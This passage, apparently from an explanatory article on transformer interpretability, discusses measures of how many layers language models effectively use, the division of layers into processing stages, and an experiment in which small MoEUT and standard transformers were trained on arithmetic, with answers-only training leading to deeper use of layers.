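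Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. For one small reasoning model, the second measure gave an effective depth of 0.75 on language understanding, 0.89 on competition mathematics and 0.07 on school mathematics. The last figure can't be a sensible estimate of how many layers the model uses.

### Stages of processing

Even so, different layers appear to do different things. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, as summarised by Csordás and colleagues, divide the layers of a language model into four stages. The earliest layers combine tokens into larger units, such as whole words. The next layers build features, later ones gather evidence for possible next tokens, and the last ones sharpen the prediction. Models still performed well without a middle layer but were sensitive to the loss of early and late layers. Other researchers found that removing half of a model's layers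 had little effect on a broad test of knowledge but a larger effect on mathematics.

The stages of a network have a real order, but abstraction doesn't have to rise through all of them. The last stages have to produce a specific token, which is concrete. Another study that Csordás and colleagues cite found that activity from intermediate layers is often more useful for other tasks than activity from the final layer. Image GPT, which predicts pixels, also had its most semantic layer in the middle. In the small sample of features from the trained Pythia model, token entropy rose until about the middle and then levelled off, which would fit this pattern, although four features per point are too few to be sure.

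### Getting more out of depth

If the late layers of a language model do little composition, the cause could be the architecture or the training. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a skill learned in layer 10 is not available in layer 40 unless the model learns it again there. Ordinary training also requires the model to predict every token, including those that nobody could predict well, such as the numbers in a mathematics question. Csordás and colleagues suspected that the late layers use their capacity to get the probabilities right for such tokens.

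They tested both possibilities by training small models, each with 244 million weights, on mathematics problems. Some were standard transformers, and others were MoEUTs, which use the same layers repeatedly, so anything learned for an early step is available for later ones. They trained each kind once to predict both questions and answers, and once to predict only answers. The table shows the models' accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

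| Model | Questions and answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Models that did not have to predict the questions used more of their layers when working on the answers. MoEUTs, which repeat their layers, used more of their depth even when they did have to predict the questions, but they were then less accurate than standard transformers on the longer problems. Using more layers is therefore not enough to make a model better. MoEUTs that did not have to predict the questions did best by far.

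All the small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. They had looked for this pattern in Llama and did not find it, and when they fine-tuned a Llama model on these problems, it mostly kept its old pattern. The evidence on how the small models used their layers is tentative because it comes from only four examples, but it suggests that a stack of layers can support step-by-step composition if training rewards it from the start.
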